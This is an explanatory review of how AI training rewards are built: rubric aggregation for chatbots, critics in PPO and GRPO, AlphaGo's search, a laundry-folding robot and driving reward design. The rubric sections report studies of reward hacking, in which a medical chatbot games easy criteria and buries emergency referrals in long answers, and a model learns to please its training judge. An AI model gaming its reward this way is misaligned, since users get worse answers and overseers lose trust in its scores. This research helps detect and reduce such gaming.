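Platforms can collect likes and viewing time automatically from every user, while surveys interrupt people, and nobody can rate every post. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, add that answers about a few posts are hard to generalize to other posts. People may also feel pressure to give respectable answers. The researchers interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts, and had them design a feed for a fictional person, partly to reduce that pressure. The resulting feeds were more reliable than one built to maximize engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between words and behavior, so the study doesn't measure how common the gap is.

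Platforms also earn money from advertising, which gives them a reason to keep people in the app even when users would rather leave. It is uncertain how much money they would lose by giving stated preferences more weight. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people clicked less on articles fitted to their ideals but were willing to pay 19% more for the service. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts can improve retention. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile political posts down the feed didn't make people like or share less, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive.

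## How are the qualities of a chatbot's answer combined into one reward?

A medical answer can be accurate but hard to follow, or clear and detailed but missing a crucial warning. Training needs a single number for each answer, so the scoring method has to determine how much one quality can make up for another. An ordinary reward model learns this trade-off from people's choices but doesn't make it explicit. Engineers can instead score each quality separately, using either a reward model with several outputs or a checklist that a language model goes through, and then combine the scores.

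### Reward models with several outputs

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a *multi-attribute reward model* called ArmoRM. Its builders froze an ordinary reward model and added a layer that turns the network's internal numbers into 19 scores, one per attribute. A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and sets the weight of each score in the final reward, so a coding question and a request for a poem can be weighted differently. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. On JudgeBench, a newer and harder test, it scores 53%, barely better than guessing.

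*Multi-Head ProbeRM* replaces the gate with a plain average. Two language models rated 20,000 answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The paper trains five small formulas to predict these ratings from the internal numbers of a frozen reward model. The reward is the mean of the five predictions, so one extra point of predicted clarity always adds 0.2.

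Keeping the scores separate didn't reduce accuracy. The larger version averaged 68.1% on four tests, compared with 67.0% for a version trained to predict the mean directly. For the smaller version, the two designs performed almost equally well. The main benefit of separate scores is that people can see why an answer scored badly.

The five qualities can have unequal influence on the reward even when it is a plain average of their scores. In one experiment, researchers damaged 200 answers in one respect at a time. Making the answers less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, which together lower the average by about 0.36. Making them less accurate lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 and the other scores by less, so the average fell by less than 0.15. Some edits may have done more damage than others, but a chatbot trained on this reward might still gain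 more from writing clearly than from being accurate.

### A checklist for each question

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular question. A judge, usually a language model, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. Rubrics are useful for questions that have no answer key, such as most requests for advice. The usual way to turn the judge's decisions into a reward is a normalized weighted sum:

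reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of all positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the answer should avoid, and it subtracts points if the answer does it. Totals below zero count as zero.

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has these four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
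| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 3 | Yes | No |
| Asks how old the baby is | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |

Answer B leaves out the most important warning and still gets the higher reward. Any weighted sum allows high scores on some qualities to make up for low scores on others, and training can teach a chatbot to exploit this.

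### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical rubrics of this kind, which typically had 20 to 30 criteria. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, a language model judged them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers then tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations published by OpenAI, using two scores. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training. It measures whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

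Training raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. The training would seem to have worked if judged only by coverage, the score that researchers usually report.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911.

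The damage was also visible when two language models compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric and without knowing which was which. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and the other 94%.

### Why easy criteria attract the model

In a weighted sum, each criterion earns a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have. If mentioning fluids, which takes almost no skill, earns as many points, the model can raise its reward faster by adding easy remarks like that one. A rubric with 30 criteria offers many chances to do this.

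The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The last column is for the alternative reward they designed, described below.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
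| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rephrasing did. An answer could drop that advice, name one extra item and get a much higher reward.

### Length, weights, judge and data

Limiting the model to answers 42% shorter left appropriateness at 27.1. The problem was the content of the answers rather than their length, and the content stayed similar when the answers were shorter.

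Changing the weights didn't help either. After the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria and removed criteria that concerned formatting or repeated others, appropriateness was 25.3. If all the criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would even then have made up only roughly 40% of the points.

A different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same collection, with no reward, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, far above the untrained model. Its rubric coverage was as good as that of the model trained with the best alternative reward, so the training data was not the problem. However, the imitation model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam.

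Another common safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior. A strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the alternative reward, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

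In the fever example, the first two criteria could form one group worth 6 points and the last two another worth 4. Answer A completes the first group and scores 0.6. Answer B completes only the second and scores 0.4, so their ranking reverses.

Grouping changes how much reward the model gets for meeting each criterion. Suppose the model warns about urgent care in 20% of its answers. Under the weighted sum, asking the baby's age always adds 0.3 to the reward. With groups, it adds 0.6 when the answer also includes the warning and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.12. If the model learns to give the warning 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.54. The model therefore gains most from meeting a criterion when it already usually meets the others in the group.

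Each group also has a *failure clause*, a sentence naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training. This table shows the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with one criterion added for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
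| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the way they are combined matters. But strict grouping isn't essential, since one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself.

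The researchers' conclusion that the criteria were not to blame seems too strong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had found a similar reversal a few months earlier and attributed it to rubrics that fail to mention important mistakes. The table also supports that explanation. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, helped the plain weighted sum almost as much as grouping did. Using the criterion and grouping together worked better than using either alone. The researchers left the criterion out of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the doctors' criteria test.

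ProRubric's answers were still less appropriate than the untrained model's. The reward still adds up the groups' points, so the model can make up for failing one group by completing others. Its answers were also three times as long as before training. The untrained model scored well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers, but these met few of the detailed criteria. Adding a mild penalty for drifting gave a better balance, with scores of 30.5 for coverage and 48.0 for appropriateness.

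#### How far to trust the judge

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the judgments behind these figures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.62 for agreement with doctors, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. It did worse on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average doctor scored 0.57.

Other judges' scores also showed that the weighted sum made answers less appropriate, but the size of the loss varied. With a judge related to the one used in training, the loss was 8 points instead of 28. Results also differed on whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. In blind comparisons of the two, the untrained model's answer won 33% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 80% with GPT-5.6-luna.

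A model can also learn to write answers that satisfy the judge used in training but not other judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this by having a stronger judge grade the same answers and tracking the criteria that only the training judge passes. In the medical experiment, the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after it.

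### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria depend on others. An answer should get less credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and it should be penalized for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph for each rubric. If the condition behind a criterion fails, the criterion keeps 60% of its score when the dependency is weak, 20% when it is strong, and none when the criterion no longer applies.

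The judge gives probabilities, so the reduction is gradual. Suppose it puts the chance that an answer uses evidence well at 90%, but the chance that the facts are right at only 30%. With a strong dependency, the score for using evidence is

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.396

instead of 0.9. The method then adds up the adjusted scores with their usual weights.

Across tests in medicine, writing and law, the graph raised one model's average score from 66.4 to 72.6 and another's from 66.6 to 73.9. Linking criteria at random didn't help, so the improvement depended on sensible links. Lv and colleagues also tried writing each condition into the criterion's wording and keeping the plain sum. This gave a little over half of the improvement, which again suggests that both the wording and the way of combining criteria matter.

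In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people favored the new method's answers in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, and the three tests also use rubrics, so a drop in appropriateness like the one in the medical experiment could have gone unnoticed.

### When one criterion dominates

Equal weights can still give criteria unequal influence if the judge is more emphatic about some of them. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges whose scores have no upper or lower limit. A score is positive if the judge leans toward "yes", negative if it leans toward "no", and larger the more confident it is. This invented example shows what can go wrong:

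| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, which meets criteria 1 and 2 | 8 | 7 | −6 | 9 |
| Answer B, which meets only criterion 3 | −5 | −6 | 30 | 19 |

Answer B wins because of a single extreme score, 30. Fan and colleagues' method sorts all the scores for a question into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each, here −6 and 8. It then moves any score outside the range between these medians to the nearer one. The 30 becomes 8, so B's total drops to −3 and A wins.

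Rescaling each criterion so that meeting it adds the same amount on average made the rankings worse, even when the researchers used the correct labels to rescale. With one judge, the share of questions whose answers were ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, while clipping raised it to 77.2%. If a judge can barely tell whether answers meet a criterion, scaling up the scores for that criterion also magnifies the judge's errors.

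In this study, the correct ranking puts answers that meet more criteria first. Clipping makes the total reflect the number of criteria met more accurately, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from raising its total by meeting the easy criteria.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, replace the sum altogether. A judge compares every pair of answers on each criterion, which gives each answer a win rate per criterion. The method then imagines one answer with the best result on every criterion and one with the worst, and computes

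reward = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, with win rates ranging from 0 to 1. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons on both gets 0.80, while one that wins 100% on the first and 60% on the second gets 0.74, although both average 80%. Among weak answers, the formula gives the uneven one a higher score. An answer with win rates of 40% and 0% gets 0.26, while one with 20% on both gets 0.20.

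The formula beat a weighted average of the same win rates by 3.2 points over four tests. But the same language model judged the answers in training and in the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to give answers that this model rates highly.

### Moving weight to unmet criteria

Weights can also change during training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fully the model's current answers meet each criterion, with the best answers counting most. It then multiplies each criterion's weight by about (1 − P)², where P is the estimate for that criterion, and rescales the weights to keep their total the same.

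For a role-play request where P is 0.9 for fluent writing and 0.4 for staying in character, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.36. If the two weights were equal at first, staying in character now counts 36 times as much as fluent writing, so improving prose that is already good adds little to the reward.

Huang and colleagues tested three models on six tests, and in all 18 comparisons a version of this method beat the best fixed rule. On general questions, one model's pass rate for criteria it had originally met poorly was 47%, compared with 39% under fixed weights, and its answers were a fifth shorter. But the method assumes that an unmet criterion deserves more attention, so it would also give more weight to a criterion that is trivial but hard to meet, or one that the judge keeps getting wrong.

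### Strict rules and unreliable judges

In these studies, a plain weighted sum could be improved without changing the criteria, but the results for strict rules conflict. Each row of the table compares a rule with a weighted sum from the same study. The rows come from different models and tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Tests | Weighted sum | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
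| Partial credit for dependent criteria (Lv and colleagues) | Medicine, writing, law | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| No credit for dependent criteria (Lv and colleagues) | Medicine, writing, law | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| Clipped scores (Fan and colleagues) | Writing | 45.8 | 52.2 |
| Distance from best and worst (Shen and colleagues) | Four general tests | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| More weight on unmet criteria (Huang and colleagues) | Six mixed tests | 43.5 | 45.7 |
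| Veto for breaking a hard rule (Huang and colleagues) | Six mixed tests | 43.5 | 40.2 |
| Lowest criterion score (Huang and colleagues) | Six mixed tests | 43.5 | 40.6 |

Vetoes and minimums did worse than the sum. One likely reason is that judges make errors. If a judge checks six criteria separately and is right 90% of the time on each, a perfect answer passes all six only 53% of the time. Requiring whole groups of criteria did help in the medical experiment, but there the judge gave one verdict for each group, so errors on single criteria had less chance to add up.

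Strict rules may work better when a program can check them. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots to act safely when they have access to tools such as web search. The reward is a weighted sum of four scores: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to tools, safe replies and helpfulness. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion penalizes the whole score it belongs to. Programs check almost every criterion, such as whether the chatbot called a required tool.

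The training cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9, while its score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. Training with a simpler reward, based on whether the chatbot refused and which tools it used, gave a risk score of 24.2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the non-negotiable criteria, because the two rewards differ in many other ways.

### Differences between subjects

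*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compares four subjects using a broader test of appropriateness. The test checks whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out useless material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Change after training on a weighted sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
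| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| General dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four cases, but the weighted sum did serious damage only in some. This is partly because the criteria differ. Many medical criteria can be met by mentioning something, and naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as many points as adding substance. A science criterion might instead require deriving a threshold energy, and in science, naming an item earned no detectable points.

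Science answers got worse in another way, becoming more complete but less focused, because the weighted sum also rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. Grouping the original science criteria recovered only about 3 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups, so the wording mattered more there than in medicine. The weighted sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1, on a test of how fully answers cover research questions, where completeness is the goal.

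Nobody has yet explained why writing improved. Possibly, a model can work extra material into a story or essay but tends to add it at the end of medical advice. The science rubrics had about 8 criteria per question and the others about 30, so the experiment can't separate the effect of subject from that of rubric length.

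## How do learned value functions guide training, search and robots?

A rubric or reward model usually scores a chatbot's answer only once, after it is finished. If a fifty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the score doesn't show which step went wrong, and it comes too late to stop the chatbot from writing the steps that follow the mistake. A learned value function, or critic, predicts the final result from any point in the process. Engineers use these predictions during training to judge which steps helped or hurt. The predictions also let a search program drop bad options early and a robot learn which of its movements saved time.

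### Which step gets the blame?

Suppose a language model solves a math problem in four steps and gets it wrong. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. Before the first step, the critic's forecast of success is 0.5. A sound first step raises it to 0.6, and a mistake in the second step lowers it to 0.2.

The *advantage* of a step measures how much better or worse things went than expected. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely. With a critic V, the simplest estimate is the reward at that step plus the change in the forecast:

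δₜ = rₜ + V(after step t) − V(before step t)

The second step gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, also counts what happened later, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

(Both formulas leave out the discount factor, which is often 1 for language models.) The advantage includes only the change at the step itself when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the later forecasts cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the forecast before the step.

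GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and every step of an answer gets the same advantage:

A = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If half the answers in the group are correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every step of a wrong answer gets −1.

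| Step | Forecast before and after | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 (the mistake) | 0.6 → 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 → 0 (wrong answer) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

When an answer is wrong, GRPO penalizes a sound first step as much as the mistake that follows it. Sound first steps appear more often in correct answers, so this error averages out, but only over many answers. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

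With λ = 0, training assigns blame to a specific step, but the choice of step depends entirely on the critic's forecasts. If the forecast doesn't drop at the mistake, the blame goes to a later step where it does drop, even if that step didn't cause the failure. With λ = 1, the critic's errors don't bias training, but luck late in the solution affects the advantage of every earlier step.

The numbers in the λ = 0 column add up to −0.5, the final reward minus the first forecast, and the forecasts in between don't affect that sum. A model therefore can't gain extra credit by repeatedly looking promising, as the ladder climber in *Montezuma's Revenge* did when its reward was really a value.

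### Why many teams dropped the critic

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model trained with GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics. The simplest reason was that critics require extra memory and computation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the critic is commonly about as large as the model it judges, so a team has to store and train two big networks instead of one. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that PPO needs 1.8 times as much computation as GRPO for the same number of answers.

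Developers also doubted that the critic improved training enough to justify using it. A critic learns from one result per answer, right or wrong, even when the answer runs to thousands of words. *OPPO* (2026) cites an earlier study, VinePPO, in which PPO's critic barely beat a random baseline on long reasoning. VinePPO replaces the critic by having the model finish the solution several times from each point of interest and using the share of correct endings as the forecast. This method needs no second network, but by the same estimate it takes 4.3 times as much computation as PPO.

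GRPO may lose less by having no critic than its formula suggests. When training adjusts a network, the calculation runs backward from later words to earlier ones. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) prove that this backward signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function in an idealized model with smoothly varying outputs. Early steps would then receive some information about their consequences even without a critic. Real language models choose separate words, which interrupts part of the backward calculation, so the proof carries over only approximately. The approximation is best when the model is nearly certain of each next word. This could help explain why GRPO works on long answers at all, but every step of a failed answer still starts from the same negative number.

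### A critic that reasons before it scores

Several groups have tried to repair the critic instead of dropping it. *TPPO* (2026) builds the critic's forecast as a running total on a log-odds scale, so that each new piece of text moves it up or down. *Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) examines whether ordinary critics are too small.

In one study, researchers froze a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often it would succeed. They measured its actual success rate by having it finish each of 14,190 partial math solutions 16 times. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and the results for any one size varied sharply across ten repeats that differed only in their random starting conditions.

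An ordinary critic reads the partial solution and outputs a number in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The researchers suspect this is the problem, because a good forecast may require working through part of the solution step by step, and a larger network of the same type can do little more of that. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, a theorem supports them for some specially constructed problems, but nobody has shown that evaluating ordinary math solutions is one of those problems.

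Their *generative critic* is a language model that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, where a token is a word or part of one, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the forecast v. The critic itself learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − (actual result − v)²

Suppose the true chance of success is 30%. A critic that forecasts 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that forecasts 0.8 earns 0.54. A critic therefore does best by forecasting the true probability.

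On the type of problem used in training, the generative critic's average squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the errors were 0.025 and 0.052, respectively. Larger generative critics were also more accurate than smaller ones.

The researchers then used the critics to train the 8-billion-parameter model, and measured its accuracy on six sets of math problems:

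| Training method | Average accuracy in the main run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% |
| PPO with an ordinary, pretrained critic | 50.39% | 50.85% |
| PPO with the generative critic | 51.90% | Only one run |

The improvement is probably real but small. The best run with an ordinary critic reached 51.23%, and GRPO did slightly better than the generative critic on the 2025 AIME. The three methods also trained for the same number of steps but not with the same amount of computation. Including the preparation of its critic, the new method used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, and the experiment doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with that much. However, the new method's lead was still growing when training stopped, and the researchers didn't try to limit its computation, which could be reduced considerably by asking for forecasts less often.

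#### Which model is the critic judging?

A critic has to forecast whether a particular model will succeed. The same half page, for example, had a value of 0.1 for the careless prover and 0.8 for the careful one. The generative critic's instructions therefore include the model's size, its recent success rate (for example, 29%), and a request to infer its abilities from the partial solution.

GPT-5 is far better at math than the small model in the experiment, but it was a poor critic. Seeing how a solution could continue is little help if the small model would never find that continuation. GPT-5's error was 0.164 without a description of the small model and 0.129 with one, while the trained critic's error was 0.058 without the description and 0.051 with it. The description evidently helps, but training on the small model's actual successes and failures helps much more.

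### When a critic is worth its cost

The comparison between PPO and GRPO depends on the *batch size*, the number of attempts that go into each update. Wei and colleagues measure how close an update comes to the ideal direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. For a batch of B attempts, this is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures how noisy the estimates are, and c measures how accurate they would be with unlimited attempts. A critic usually reduces the noise, but its errors also lower c. Larger batches reduce the noise without changing c.

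Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000. With 100 attempts per update, PPO scores 0.46 and GRPO scores 0.21. With 10,000 attempts, PPO scores 0.79 and GRPO scores 0.87. Their scores are equal at about 4,200 attempts per update.

More than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, followed this pattern. In one set, a small model learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points. PPO with 128 attempts did as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours on one high-end chip instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, the two performed equally well, but GRPO needed 18–29% less computation. On short math problems, the best of three versions of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 or 16 attempts. One version still led with 256 attempts, but none did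 with 1,024 or more.

How PPO compared with GRPO also depended on how much weight PPO gave to the critic. The version that relied on the critic most could give the actual result less than 0.01% of the weight at the start of a long attempt, and GRPO overtook it in six of seven settings. The version that relied on the critic least always gave the result about half the weight or more, and GRPO overtook it only in three of the simplest settings.

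A critic therefore seems most useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or computation, as when a software agent runs dozens of commands. However, the evidence for such agents comes from a single training run per setting. The critics were also given the hidden tests or the reference answer, which were withheld from the model being trained. This is a fair way to train, since the critic isn't needed afterward, but it works only for tasks that have such tests or answers.

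### Stopping a game before the end

Value functions had an earlier success in board games. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. Older programs evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, fairly random moves and counting the wins.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a *value network* to predict the winner from a board position. David Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. When they had earlier used many positions from each game, the network memorized the results of those games instead of learning to judge positions.

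The search repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that the search hasn't yet evaluated. A move is promising if its average value so far is high, or if a second network recommends it and the search has rarely tried it.
2. Estimate the chance of winning from that position.
3. Include this estimate in the average of every move that led there.

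After searching, the program plays the move it tried most often. Suppose move A has an estimated 0.6 chance of winning and move B 0.5. The search looks further into A first and finds a strong reply by the opponent, after which the estimated chance is 0.2. A's average falls to 0.4, and the search turns to B. It has corrected its high first estimate of A without playing either game to the end.

In the second step, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used only the network's estimate. It played against itself and trained its network to predict the winner and the moves that the search had favored. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time, in a match while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 60 million.

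### Choosing among unfinished answers

*Value-guided search* applies the same idea to text. A common way to get better answers from a language model is to generate eight complete ones and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. With a critic, the model could write the first quarter of each of eight answers, then finish the two that the critic scores highest. This would mean generating the equivalent of 8 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3.5 full answers instead of 8, plus the computation needed to run the critic.

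The saving is worthwhile only if the critic picks good openings. *Bringing Value Models Back* tested this by giving critics several continuations of the same solution and checking how often they chose the one most likely to succeed:

| Continuations to choose from | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 71.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 49.2% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

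The generative critic is clearly better, but it fails to pick the best of eight continuations two times out of three. These figures probably make both critics look worse than they are. The researchers estimated each continuation's true chance of success from 32 completions, and such an estimate can easily be off by 0.09, so which of several similar continuations counted as "best" was partly luck. The second-best continuation may also be almost as likely to succeed.

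The compute required is a bigger obstacle. The continuations averaged about 120 tokens, so a critic that writes 300 tokens about each one produces more text than it evaluates. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, evaluated each position in a single pass. When a program can check a language model's answers, finishing more answers and testing them all may take less compute than using a critic.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

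*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence used a value function to train a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot's control model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

The robot then practiced. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes took over by remote control to correct a mistake. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty at the end if the attempt failed. In a successful attempt, the value of any moment is minus the number of steps left. A separate network learned from all the attempts so far to predict this value from the images and the instruction.

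Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and is forecast to need 60 more seconds. If the forecast ten seconds later is 50 seconds, the robot is on schedule and the advantage is zero. If it is 40, the robot has gained ten seconds. If the shirt has slipped and the forecast is now 90, the last ten seconds of movement have put the robot 40 seconds behind schedule.

Physical Intelligence uses these advantages to label every movement in the training data "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the movement's advantage is above a threshold for the task. The model learns to imitate both kinds of movement, each with its label, and is given the "positive" label when it controls the robot in use. Clumsy attempts remain useful as examples of what the negative label means. Corrections by people are always labeled positive, on the assumption that people make good corrections. Unlike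 PPO, this method doesn't need to know how likely the model was to choose each action, a probability that models that generate smooth movements don't readily provide.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The robot succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except varied laundry, and once made espresso for 13 hours straight. In one test without human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. Another test targeted a single error, leaving the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

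A value function alone doesn't explain these results. The researchers gave the same data to two older methods, and neither improved much on the robot's skill before practice. One used the same value function to give better movements more weight. The other was a version of PPO, which works best on fresh attempts by the current model, so the comparison doesn't rule PPO out for robots in general. The system still needs people to judge attempts and reset the scene.

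Other developers have built the forecast into the control model. *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes PsiBorg, which receives a picture of the goal, predicts how long reaching it will take, and uses that prediction to choose its next movements. Its developers found that this worked much better than using the picture alone. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, as it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot*.

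The espresso robot's reward contains value judgments too. Raters assess several qualities of each attempt, but the researchers combine these into a single yes or no, so the robot gets no extra reward for folding a shirt more neatly than required. The size of the failure penalty also determines how much risk the robot should take to save time. If a failure is penalized as heavily as 200 extra seconds, the robot should accept up to a 5 percentage point higher chance of failure to save 10 seconds. That may be fine for laundry, but a self-driving car needs a much larger penalty for failure.

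### Which trips does a driving reward prefer?

A value function predicts future reward, so even a perfect prediction will guide a car badly if the reward is wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and developed a way to check those publications' reward formulas without training a car.

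The check compares the total reward for two trips that almost everyone would rank in the same order. In the first trip, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Of the nine formulas that the researchers could test this way, seven gave the trip with the crash the higher total.

Suppose a formula gives a car 10 points per kilometer and subtracts 30 for a crash. On a 10-kilometer trip, crashing halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points and staying parked scores 0, so the formula ranks the crash higher. Raising the penalty to 60 corrects the order, because the crash then scores −10.

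The new formula still rewards reckless driving when the outcome is uncertain. A completed trip earns 100 points, which offsets ten crashes at −10 each. A car that crashes on ten trips out of eleven, or once every 6 kilometers, therefore scores the same on average as one that stays parked. To break even at one crash per million kilometers, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

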